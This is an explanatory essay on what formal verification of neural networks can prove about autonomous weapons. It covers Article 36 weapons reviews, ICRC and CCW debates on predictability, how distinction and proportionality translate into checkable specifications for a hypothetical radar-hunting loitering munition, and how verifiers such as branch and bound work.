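# What formal verification of neural networks can certify about weapon behavior

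## What weapons law asks and what a proof about a neural network states

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips, railway signalling and aircraft software. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have extended it to neural networks, which are trained to do tasks such as recognizing objects in images or steering vehicles. Armed forces now build these networks into weapons, and before a state fields a new weapon, its lawyers have to decide whether soldiers could use it lawfully. That is hard when a component's behavior comes from millions of trained numbers rather than written rules. A proof can help the lawyers only to the extent that the property it establishes is relevant to the legal question.

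### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, requires its parties to conduct a legal review of new weapons before using them. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes the review's role as gatekeeping. A state may not use a weapon that would break the law in all circumstances, but it may use one that would break the law only in some, under conditions that exclude those circumstances.

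The review reaches further into a weapon than its warhead. The Netherlands and Switzerland have stated that a targeting sensor installed as a critical part of a missile system belongs in the review of that system, and Buchan applies the same reasoning to software that is critical to an attack. A neural network that picks out targets therefore falls squarely within the review. (Whether a later change to the network calls for another review is a separate matter.)

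Article 36 does not specify who must conduct a weapons review. Some states reportedly keep standing committees. Others can convene a committee as needed or assign the review to a single defense ministry official, and Buchan thinks that even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser could conduct one. Reviewers need legal expertise above all, but they must also understand the weapon well enough to interpret test results, computer models and the way developers trained the system. They do not have to be engineers, but in practice they must work closely with them. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could do this for a weapon built on AI.

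Even a well-staffed committee will struggle to review such a weapon. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network gives the answers it gives, so good test results may be, in Buchan's words, "more luck than judgement". The training data may be thin, synthetic or biased. A system that keeps learning can acquire behavior that no test covered, and an enemy can alter an object's appearance to mislead the software. Buchan gives the example of a system that mistakes a school bus for a military transport. Despite these problems, the technical experts have to persuade the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they fail, the reviewers can restrict the weapon to defensive use or to stable surroundings, require direct human control, or refuse approval.

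Few states seem to carry out reviews. More than 170 are party to the Protocol, but Buchan, relying on a 2019 article, puts the number known to review new weapons at fewer than 20. That figure is old, and it leaves out states whose reviews are unknown to outsiders, since governments usually keep them secret. Still, the true number would have to be far higher for most parties to be meeting their obligation.

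The United States does conduct reviews, under a Defense Department policy that requires one when the department acquires a weapon or weapon system. It never joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it as a treaty. It also denies that the article reflects customary law, the unwritten law that arises when states generally follow a practice and regard it as obligatory. Israel, also outside the Protocol, takes a similar position. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that a duty to review also follows from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states must "respect and ensure respect" for the laws of war. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires a review before a weapon is fielded, but thinks the review need only cover the laws of war and need not begin during study and development.

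### Weapons that are indiscriminate by nature

One rule that a review must apply, and that bears directly on neural networks, is the ban in customary law on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. These are weapons that a user cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. The ban comes from the principle of distinction, under which parties to a conflict may attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. It covers the weapon itself in the normal or expected circumstances of its use, while a separate ban on indiscriminate *attacks* covers one use of a weapon on one occasion. For example, a soldier can fire an accurate rifle indiscriminately, even though the rifle is not indiscriminate by nature.

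For most weapons the test is about ballistics, such as whether a shell lands near the point where the gunner aimed it. An autonomous weapon has no gunner in that sense. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, explains that the user instead activates the weapon with a target profile, a general description such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The weapon strikes when its sensor readings match that profile. The user does not know in advance which object it will strike, or exactly when and where.

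Directing such a weapon at a military objective thus depends on four technical conditions. The profile must describe only military objectives, the sensor must detect the relevant features correctly, the software must trigger a strike on the right information, and the munition must hit what the software selected. If any of these fails often, or in ways nobody can foresee, the user is no longer directing the weapon at anything. This is why the ICRC ties the ban to reliability, accuracy and predictability. It regards the use of a weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain as "tantamount to blind firing".

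The ICRC considers that opacity alone can make a weapon indiscriminate by nature if it prevents the user from understanding the weapon. It is most concerned about systems that change how they function after launch. It also doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of complex swarms, whose behavior engineers can describe only with probability distributions.

Engineers may be able to prove limits on what a neural network will do without being able to explain why it does it. In the summary of its paper, the ICRC calls for a ban on weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict *or* explain, but its recommendation in the body of the paper uses *and*. Read strictly, the "and" version would ban a weapon with proven limits but no explanation, while the "or" version might allow it. The inconsistency is probably loose drafting rather than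 a considered position, but a reviewer assessing a weapon with such a proof would need to know which wording the ICRC meant.

### The UN talks and the words "predictable" and "explainable"

States have argued over the same vocabulary at the United Nations in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) drafted "elements of an instrument", or building blocks for a possible future agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) characterized these weapons as integrated combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

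By July 2026 the draft contained a paragraph, numbered 40(c) in the final debate, that required these systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep it. The ICRC argued that the paragraph, together with a prohibition on systems whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, made the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons something states could apply.

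At the final session, from August 31 to September 4, states agreed little on what the words meant. According to the United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Australia complained that the terms have separate technical meanings and wanted "adequately" in front of them. Singapore and Japan supported such a qualifier, and Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability the text required. The United Kingdom said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. It proposed "sufficiently predictable", and wanted explainability to mean that the people who decide on a system's development and use can understand its behavior. Mexico and Spain defended the terms as foundations of compliance with the law. Ukraine, which is at war, considered the paragraph common sense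 because any responsible user wants a weapon to be reliable and predictable.

A delegate from Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, said that no treaty on the laws of war lists predictability as a separate requirement, but that several rules depend on it. A commander who must weigh the expected civilian harm of an attack has to be able to foresee the attack's effects. The delegate therefore suggested writing the substance of each term into the paragraphs where it mattered, so that it would remain if paragraph 40(c) were removed.

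The adopted report dropped the paragraph's terms. According to a Washington Post account based on anonymous sources and relayed in Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), American and Russian diplomats reworked the text during the last 15 hours of the talks and removed the demand for "predictable and reliable" operation. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) confirms that the report no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and also names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened it. Some of the substance remained, much as Utrecht had hoped. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report a week later at a meeting covered in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. He said its safeguards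 rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. At the same meeting, Austria regretted the last-minute deletion of important paragraphs.

The report then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at around two in the morning on the last night, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The expert group will now work on a text through 2027 and 2028. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) reports that states will decide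 only afterwards whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Russia holds that existing law already covers these weapons. The United States prefers voluntary norms and, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

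A lawyer who reviews an autonomous weapon today therefore applies Article 36 or its policy equivalent, the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the general rules on attacks. No treaty specifies how predictable the weapon must be. Paragraph 40(c), with its "adequately", would still have left the lawyer to set that threshold. The greater loss is that the text no longer names those headings, under which states would have had to produce evidence.

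### What a verification claim states

Once its weights are frozen after training, a neural network is a fixed function from numbers to numbers. The input might be the brightness values of an image, and the output a score for each kind of object the network can recognize. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights, adds them up and applies a simple operation, very often one that replaces negative values with zero. Every weight is open to inspection, so the label "black box" is a little misleading. People lack a readable reason for the result, but a proof does not need one.

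Write *f* for the network. A verification claim then has this form:

**For every input *x* in a set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) lies in a set *Y*.**

*X* is the range of inputs that the claim covers, and *Y* is the range of acceptable outputs. The specification is the precise statement of both. The ICRC says that before activating an autonomous weapon, commanders must satisfy themselves that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, across the whole area and for the whole time that the weapon is active. Like the claim about the network, this requirement covers every member of a set, but the set consists of situations in the world rather than lists of numbers.

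A network small enough to check by hand shows what a proof involves. It has one input and two artificial neurons:

*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1)

Let *X* be all numbers from 0 to 2, and let the claim be that the output never exceeds 1. A tester would try some inputs. At 0 the output is 0, at 0.5 it is 0.5, and at 2 it is 1, all of which agree with the claim. But each test checks only one of infinitely many inputs. With a few more neurons, the function could have a spike one ten-thousandth wide, and a thousand evenly spaced tests could all miss it. The proof has two cases. If *x* is at most 1, the second term is zero and the output equals *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is more than 1, the output is *x* − (*x* − 1), which is exactly 1. These cases cover all of *X*, so the claim holds for every input in it.

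Programs called verifiers do this automatically for larger networks. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every property it accepts, either by proving it or by finding a counterexample, an input in *X* that produces a forbidden output.

Many verifiers are sound but not complete because they save time by using rough estimates. In the small network above, the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. A verifier that considers the terms separately can conclude only that their difference lies between −1 and 2. This is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 2. The output also never exceeds 1, but the verifier can't prove that from these bounds, so it returns "unknown". Splitting the range at 1, as the proof by cases did, gives the exact answer but takes more computation. In a real network,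 the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Soundness matters most to a legal reviewer, because a "proved" result from an unsound tool is no stronger evidence than a run of successful tests. Incompleteness is a smaller problem, since an "unknown" result provides neither a guarantee nor evidence of a fault. A counterexample is the most informative result, because it is a specific input on which the network breaks the specification, and the engineers can then ask whether a camera could produce it.

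### The example weapon

The example here is a hypothetical loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then flies into it. It may attack only vehicle-mounted air-defense radars, only inside a 10 km by 10 km square, and only for 30 minutes. It flies at 50 meters per second, so it crosses the square from side to side in 200 seconds and can cover 90 km in the time allowed. If nothing turns it back, it can fly well outside the permitted area.

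| Part | Task | A claim that engineers might try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Color camera, 640 by 640 pixels | Supplies the images | None; it is a physical device |
| Neural target recognizer | Scores each image for the presence of a radar vehicle | No image in a given set receives a radar score high enough to permit an attack |
| Neural flight controller | Turns position, heading and speed into steering commands | From any starting state in a given set, the weapon stays inside the square for a stated time |
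| Rule-based engagement layer | Decides whether the weapon may attack a recognized target | No sequence of events leads to an attack after the 30 minutes have run out |
| Runtime monitor | Watches the flight and can override the neural controller | The override always comes early enough to keep the weapon inside the square |

The weapon is a fairly easy legal case. The ICRC lists military radars among the usual targets of today's autonomous weapons. Radars are military objectives by nature, so their status is unlikely to change between launch and strike, whereas the status of a person or a requisitioned bus might. The weapon's limits on area and time are also the kind the ICRC wants. However, the ICRC notes that armed forces generally use such weapons where no civilians are present, and this definition allows civilian traffic in the square.

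Suppose the reviewers share Buchan's worry about the school bus. The engineers take a photograph of a bus. They let *X* be every image in which each color value, on a scale of 0 to 255, differs from the photograph by at most 2, and they let *Y* be all outputs with a radar score too low to permit an attack. An image from this camera consists of 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 numbers. With five possible values for each, *X* contains 5 to the power of 1,228,800 images, a number with about 859,000 digits. If a sound verifier returns "proved", every one of those images gives an output in *Y*. If a laboratory tested a billion images every second for a century, the number tested would have only 19 digits.

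But every image in *X* is a near copy of one photograph, and most people could not tell them apart. Images of the same bus from behind, at dusk, or half hidden by a tree are outside *X*, so the proof does not cover how the recognizer behaves on them.

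## Turning the rule of distinction into properties a computer can check

The specification for the school bus mentions only color values and scores, while the law is about civilians, military objectives and excessive harm, none of which a camera measures. Before a proof can help a reviewer, somebody has to translate the legal duties into conditions a program can evaluate, and the reviewer has to know which parts of the law the translation leaves out.

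### The duties in the Protocol

Most of the relevant duties are in Articles 48, 51, 52 and 57 of Additional Protocol I (ICRC, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*). Article 48 contains the basic rule of distinction, which binds the parties at all times.

Article 51 protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers call the rule against such harm proportionality.

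Article 52(2) sets two tests that an object must pass to be a military objective. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The ICRC gives the examples of a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Each is an ordinary civilian object until circumstances change, whereas a military radar contributes to military action by its nature.

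Under the precautions in Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances prevent it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

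All these duties fall on people, so no property of a weapon amounts to compliance. The clearest example is the duty to choose suitable weapons, which requires comparing the available options. A proof about one weapon cannot show that the attacker had no better option. The ICRC argues, for instance, that an attacker may have to use a different available weapon if it would let a person intervene before the strike.

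### Measurements, labels and judgments

Suppose that the example weapon has a radio link over which its operator can order it to abort. An ideal specification might then look like this:

**On every possible flight, if the weapon attacks an object at time *t*, then:**

- *t* is at most 1,800 seconds after activation;
- the object is inside the 10 km by 10 km square;
- the weapon has not received an abort command more than two seconds before *t*;
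- the object is a vehicle-mounted air-defense radar;
- the object is a military objective at time *t*;
- the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

Engineers can write the conditions on time, area and abort exactly, because a clock, a navigation receiver and a radio can supply the quantities involved. The numbers need some thought, since a weapon flying at 50 meters per second with a two-second reaction time travels another 100 meters after an abort order arrives. The abort condition covers only orders that arrive, so if the enemy jams the radio, the weapon can satisfy the condition and still attack against its operator's wishes.

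The radar condition needs a perception label because the software has only the recognizer's score for an image of an object to indicate whether the object is a radar. Engineers therefore have to write the condition as "the recognizer scored the object above the threshold". This is not equivalent to "the object is a radar", and engineers have no formal definition of a radar's appearance that would connect the two statements.

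The last two conditions require a judgment of context, which is hardest when people are involved. The ICRC describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The civilian remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but the theft counts as direct participation in hostilities if the aim is to help the enemy. A camera would record the same movements in both cases. Article 41 of the Protocol protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, but in sensor data a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender may look much like one about to fire.

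For the example weapon, the split looks like this:

| Duty | Measured quantity | Perception label | Judgment of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives (Articles 48 and 52) | Position inside the square; time since activation | "Air-defense radar" | Does destroying this radar still offer a definite military advantage? |
| Spare civilians and surrendering soldiers (Articles 41 and 51) | None | "Person" near the vehicle | Is the person taking a direct part in hostilities, or surrendering? |
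| Make no indiscriminate attacks (Article 51) | Distance from aim point to impact | No civilian vehicle scores as a radar | Which civilian vehicles should the user expect in the square? |
| Cause no excessive civilian harm (Articles 51 and 57) | Distance from the target to listed homes and hospitals | "Bus" or "person" within the blast radius | Is the expected harm excessive for this radar at this time? |
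| Verify the target (Article 57) | Number of images; distance to the object in each | "Air-defense radar" in every image | Was any further check feasible? |
| Cancel if the facts change (Article 57) | Seconds between an abort command and the turn away | "Bus" enters the view | Has it become apparent that the attack would be unlawful? |
| Warn civilians (Article 57) | Time between warning and launch | None | Do the circumstances permit a warning? |
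| Choose the least dangerous target (Article 57) | Distance from each candidate to listed buildings | Which candidates are radars | Are the military advantages similar? |

Engineers can get the strongest proofs in the second column, which gives them a reason to move as much of the law as possible into it. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that is also titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, describe "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting in which some states presume that any person or object is a legitimate target. Under that presumption, a weapon would need only its position to decide whether an attack was allowed, and the specification would fit on one line. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac consider that location alone is arguably not enough to meet the legal duties. In the example, the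 square limits where the weapon may attack, but it does not make the cars inside it legitimate targets.

In the ICRC's view, technical features such as self-deactivation do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions, so proving that a feature works does not prove that the duty has been met. Such features do affect the choice between weapons, because the law may require an attacker to prefer one that a person can stop quickly.

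### "Any and all possible strikes"

The ICRC requires users to assess all possible strikes before activation because they cannot know which object will trigger the weapon. (It acknowledges that states disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins.) Written as a verification claim, the requirement is:

**For every strike *s* that the weapon could carry out, *s* is lawful.**

A single possible unlawful strike would be a counterexample to the claim that a weapon makes only lawful strikes. But a verifier could not check that claim, because it has no definition of "lawful". The ICRC says that the definitions of "combatant" and "military objective" require assessments of context and values, which "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula".

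The word "could" is also imprecise. The ICRC asks users to account for "all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances", so the set excludes strikes that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. If the square is farmland, combine harvesters on the roads in August are foreseeable, but a traveling fairground with a rotating ride on a truck may not be. A lawyer has to decide what counts as reasonably foreseeable before an engineer can write down the set.

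The ICRC seems both to demand a proof and to deny that one is possible, but these positions conflict less if the proof doesn't have to cover every lawful strike. Engineers need only a set of *permitted* strikes that are all lawful, and that set can be much smaller than the set of all lawful strikes. For example, a rule against attacking anything within 500 meters of a building would forbid many lawful attacks, which is a military disadvantage but violates no law. A verifier can then try to prove that the weapon makes only permitted strikes, while people judge whether all permitted strikes would be lawful. The ICRC's position leads toward this division of labor, since it considers the assessment possible only if strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings limit the number of outcomes.

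People must still make a difficult judgment about strikes that have not happened yet, on objects that nobody has seen. If the permitted set includes everything the recognizer labels as a radar, it may also include buses that the recognizer mislabels.

### Good faith and error

American doctrine instead emphasizes commanders' good-faith judgment. When the Department of Defense announced its 2023 revision of the Law of War Manual, which sets out its understanding of the law for its forces, it said that the law does not prevent commanders from acting quickly, even in high-intensity conflicts, on "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time".

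The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from West Point's law-of-war center, quotes the central passage, which requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The presumption is a starting point for the commander's "good faith exercise of military judgment". The manual had previously expressed concern that such a presumption might increase the risk to civilians. Another post in the Lieber Institute series calls the new rule analogous to the one in Additional Protocol I.

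A good-faith standard evaluates the decision rather than its result. Under this standard, if a commander has sound reasons to believe that only radars will trigger the weapon and it hits a crane truck, the mistake alone does not make the attack unlawful. Demanding proof that no such mistake is possible would go beyond what the law requires.

The wording of the Protocol gives this view considerable support. Attackers must do everything "feasible", weigh harm that "may be expected" against advantage they have "anticipated", and cancel when a problem "becomes apparent". These terms all depend on what people knew or could have found out. The ICRC explains that "feasible" means practicable, and wants users to be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate, which is hard to read as a demand for zero error. The ICRC and the Pentagon seem to differ more about how much a user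 must work out before activating the weapon, and how tightly the user must restrict it to make that possible.

Under a good-faith standard, a weapon can be lawful without a proof, but a counterexample can make its use hard to defend. Suppose a verifier finds an image of a bus that the recognizer scores as a radar, and engineers confirm that the camera could produce it. The image is then part of the information available, and a commander who knows of it and activates the weapon over a bus route would struggle to claim good faith. The ICRC would go further and call the attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger a strike. The example weapon operates where there is civilian traffic, so its reviewers must address this problem.

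The presumption of protection is fairly easy to turn into software. The default is "do not attack", and the weapon needs positive evidence to attack. But neither the Protocol nor the quoted passage of the manual sets a numerical threshold for that evidence, so an engineer who sets the score threshold at 0.9 instead of 0.99 is making a legal choice, perhaps without realizing it.

### Writing the legal tests as formulas

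Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac found two camps at the UN talks on whether a machine could carry out the legal evaluation itself. The first, which includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and Australia, would allow it and sees the limits as mainly technical. Developers would write indicators of a military objective and a decision method in advance, and how well these worked would depend on the target and the surroundings. The second camp, which includes Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement (for which Venezuela submitted a paper), holds that distinction, proportionality and precautions require human value judgments, however good the technology becomes.

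If machines may evaluate proportionality, a proof that the software applies a correct test would count directly toward compliance. If only people may evaluate it, the same proof could not replace their judgment, but proven limits on where and when the weapon attacks would still inform that judgment.

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022), worked out what such software might look like. They designed a hypothetical system that performs every legal test in a commander's targeting process. It is a hybrid. Data-driven components, possibly neural networks, interpret the battlefield and predict the results of each possible attack, and written rules then apply the law. The rules use two numbers for each option: the military advantage *MA* and the incidental harm to civilians *IH*. An attack passes the proportionality test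 if

*IH* / *MA* ≤ *p*

where *p* is the threshold of excessiveness. To minimize harm, the system chooses the option with the lowest ratio of *IH* to *MA*. For the rule on choosing between targets, it compares options with similar advantage and takes the one with less harm.

Rules this simple are good candidates for proof, but it is less clear that they match the law. Kwik and colleagues give no value for *p*. A fixed ratio also sets no ceiling on civilian harm, because a large enough military advantage can justify any amount. This is one reading of "excessive", but the treaty does not state it.

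The rule for minimizing harm raises a similar doubt. If one option has a harm of 2 and an advantage of 10, and another has a harm of 6 and an advantage of 40, their harm-to-advantage ratios are 0.2 and 0.15, so the system chooses the second option, which does three times as much harm. Kwik and colleagues note that commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage, and the choice might be lawful on that ground. A lawyer would still ask whether the smaller attack would have been enough.

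Their formula for choosing between targets has a plainer fault. When two options differ widely in advantage, Article 57(3) does not require choosing one over the other, but the formula as printed requires the system to select the second. Because the formula applies to every pair in both orders, it requires selecting each option over the other. This is probably a slip, but it shows one benefit of formalization, since mistakes are much easier to find in a formula than in a paragraph.

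Most of the legal difficulty is in the inputs. To obtain *MA* and *IH*, Kwik and colleagues propose that people score many possible results by how far each one serves values such as military advantage or civilian life. A regression model, which learns to predict numbers from examples, then scores new results the same way. The commander supplies the goals as minimum scores. Other components generate the available attacks and estimate how likely each result is.

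Suppose *p* is 0.5, and a strike on a radar has a harm of 3 and an advantage of 10. The ratio of harm to advantage is 0.3, which is below *p*, so the strike passes. If the people who labeled the training data had put the advantage at 5, the ratio would be 0.6 and the same strike would fail, even though the software applied its rule correctly in both cases.

The weapon also cannot determine the military advantage of a strike from an image. The ICRC discusses a nearly identical case, in which a force launches loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defense system. The attacker may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. Destroying a radar may therefore offer a large advantage shortly before friendly aircraft arrive and a much smaller one after they have gone, though the radar looks the same to the camera.

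Kwik and colleagues give no formula for distinction. They assign it to the stage at which a commander analyzes targets, but their list of software modules includes no separate test for it, so the components that interpret the battlefield would have to tell lawful targets from protected people and objects. They accept that telling combatants from civilians may remain very difficult, and are more hopeful about telling military from civilian aircraft. They propose formal and legal verification for the written rules and statistical checks for the components that supply the numbers. Even in this design, which is meant to automate the law, proof covers the arithmetic, while people or learned models supply the facts and values.

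### Targets that are military by nature

The ICRC's recommendation to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature might avoid these problems. Such targets have a more stable status and are usually easier to tell apart from civilian objects. According to the ICRC, a weapon is unlikely to confuse a military submarine with a merchant ship, but a utility truck that soldiers have taken over looks like the trucks of fleeing civilians. States and experts consulted by SIPRI also thought that attackers could rely more on technical indicators for such targets.

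The ICRC says only that the risk of striking a protected object is lower. If the argument held completely, engineers could replace "military objective" with "air-defense radar" in the specification, and only the perception problem would remain. Three awkward cases show why the risk does not disappear.

In the first case, friendly troops overrun the site ten minutes after launch and capture the radar vehicle intact. The recognizer labels it correctly, but destroying it no longer offers the attacker any advantage. Lawyers might treat the strike as friendly fire rather than a breach of distinction, because Article 49 defines attacks as violence "against the adversary". However, the captured crew may be standing beside the vehicle, and Article 41 protects prisoners from attack. A simpler example is a radar that an earlier strike has already destroyed. Hitting it again offers no definite military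 advantage, so it is no longer a military objective, even if it still looks like one.

A commander can reduce the risk of a capture by choosing the square carefully. Friendly ground troops moving at 30 km per hour cover 15 km in half an hour, so they could not reach a square farther away than that while the weapon is active. The specification then relies on an assumption about troop movements that a verifier cannot check.

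With a decoy, such as an inflatable radar on an old truck, the label itself is wrong. Article 37 lists decoys among the lawful ruses of war, so the attacker has to expect them. Destroying one is probably lawful in itself, since it is enemy equipment with a military purpose, but decoys can make a strike disproportionate. If half the apparent radars in the square are decoys not worth destroying, the expected advantage of a strike falls by half while the danger to people nearby stays the same. In the numerical example, the advantage drops from 10 to 5 and the ratio rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so the strike is no longer permitted. The ICRC therefore expects users to understand how a weapon reacts to deception.

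Even if a radar beside a hospital is correctly labeled a military objective, striking it may still be unlawful. The defender may well have broken the law by putting it there, since Article 51 forbids using civilians to shield military objectives and Article 58 requires parties to avoid, as far as feasible, placing such objectives near densely populated areas. But neither breach releases the attacker from the duties to take precautions and avoid excessive harm. Knowing that the radar is a military objective does not settle whether striking it is worth the risk to the patients.

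Engineers can turn that judgment into a measurement for known hospitals by listing their coordinates and forbidding attacks within 500 meters of each one. A single exclusion zone covers about 0.8 square kilometers, less than 1% of the square, and software can check the property "no attack inside an exclusion zone." The weapon will therefore pass up some radars that a commander could lawfully have attacked. But a clinic that opened in a tent last week is not on the list, so the weapon can attack a radar right next to it and still satisfy the specification.

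## How verifiers prove a property and how large a network they can handle

To prove the school-bus specification, a verifier calculates an upper bound on the radar score of any image in *X*. The bound can be loose. If the threshold for an attack is 0.9 and the verifier shows that the score never exceeds 0.7, the property holds, even if the true maximum is only 0.3. But a sound verifier must never calculate a bound below the true maximum. Most leading tools start with quick, loose bounds and use more computation only where those fail to prove the property.

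### Bounding a small network in three ways

Engineers call the operation that replaces negative values with zero a ReLU (rectified linear unit), so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁)

Suppose the specification requires that *y* never exceed 0.2.

The quickest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. Here *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. ReLU(*x*₁) also lies between 0 and 1. The largest possible first term minus the smallest possible second term is 1, so *y* ≤ 1. As with the earlier one-input network, this bound is too loose because the method treats the terms separately. The first term reaches 1 only if *x*₁ is 1, and then the second term is also 1 rather than 0. In a deep network, these errors build up from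 layer to layer.

Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. It replaces each bent ReLU curve with straight lines that lie above and below it. If *z* can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the line joining the two ends of the curve lies on or above it everywhere:

ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

For the first ReLU, *l* is −1 and *u* is 1, so ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2. The second ReLU needs no approximation, because *x*₁ is never negative and ReLU(*x*₁) is simply *x*₁. Putting these together gives

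*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 − *x*₁ = (1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂)/2

The right-hand side is largest when both inputs are 0, so *y* ≤ 0.5. This is better, because part of *x*₁ has cancelled out, but it is still above 0.2. (When a verifier needs a line below the curve, it can use any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1. The best tools search for the slopes that give the tightest final bound.)

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem at the bend in the first ReLU. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the first term is exactly *x*₁ − *x*₂, so *y* = −*x*₂, which is at most 0. If *x*₁ is less than *x*₂, the first term is 0, so *y* = −*x*₁, which is at most 0. The two cases cover every input, so *y* ≤ 0 and the specification holds. No tighter bound exists, since *y* is 0 when both inputs are 0. That point would be a counterexample if the specification were *y* ≤ −0.1.

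In a larger network, the verifier splits the problem into two cases at one ReLU, bounds both again, and drops any case that meets the specification. It repeats this until no cases are left, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out. After 30 rounds of splitting, there could be about a billion cases.

The second ReLU never needed a split because its input could not change sign. Engineers call such a neuron stable. A smaller input set makes more neurons stable. With *x*₁ between 0.8 and 1 and *x*₂ between 0 and 0.2, the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0.6. Both neurons are then stable, and the linear calculation gives *y* = −*x*₂ ≤ 0 without any split. Smaller input sets need fewer splits, which is largely why proofs about big image networks tend to cover only tiny changes to an image.

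### Why exact verification can take so long

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an early exact verifier for ReLU networks. They also proved, by turning a logic puzzle into a network, that the problem it solves is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, asks for a way to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause looks like "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning true. One neuron is enough to score this clause:

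1 − ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*)

The score is 0 if *a* and *b* are false and *c* is true, the only combination that makes the clause false, and 1 for the other seven. Inputs such as 0.5 would be neither true nor false, so two more neurons check each variable *x* by computing ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is zero only when *x* is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input to the network makes every clause score 1 and every variable's check equal 0. A verifier that quickly settled every specification would therefore also quickly solve every such puzzle.

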